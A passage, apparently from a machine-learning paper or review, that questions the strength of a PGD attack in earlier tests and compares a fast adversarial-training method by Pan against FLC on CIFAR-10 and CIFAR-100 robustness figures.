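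The PGD attack in these tests may also have been weak. The unfiltered PreAct-ResNet-18 scored 31.7% under FGSM and 32.5% under PGD, but a strong PGD attack should lower the score more than FGSM does. The paper reports no AutoAttack results for these networks.

More recent fast methods reach higher robustness without anti-aliased pooling. Pan adds two terms to the training loss that keep the network's outputs on clean and attacked images similar. When accuracy on held-out images under PGD drops, the method resets the weights to their running average. This gave 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 over four runs with no collapse, and 27.2% on CIFAR-100. The best FLC results were 38.4% and 15.4%, though with different training recipes. Pan also reports that the reset fails with plain FGSM training because the running average eventually loses its robustness too.
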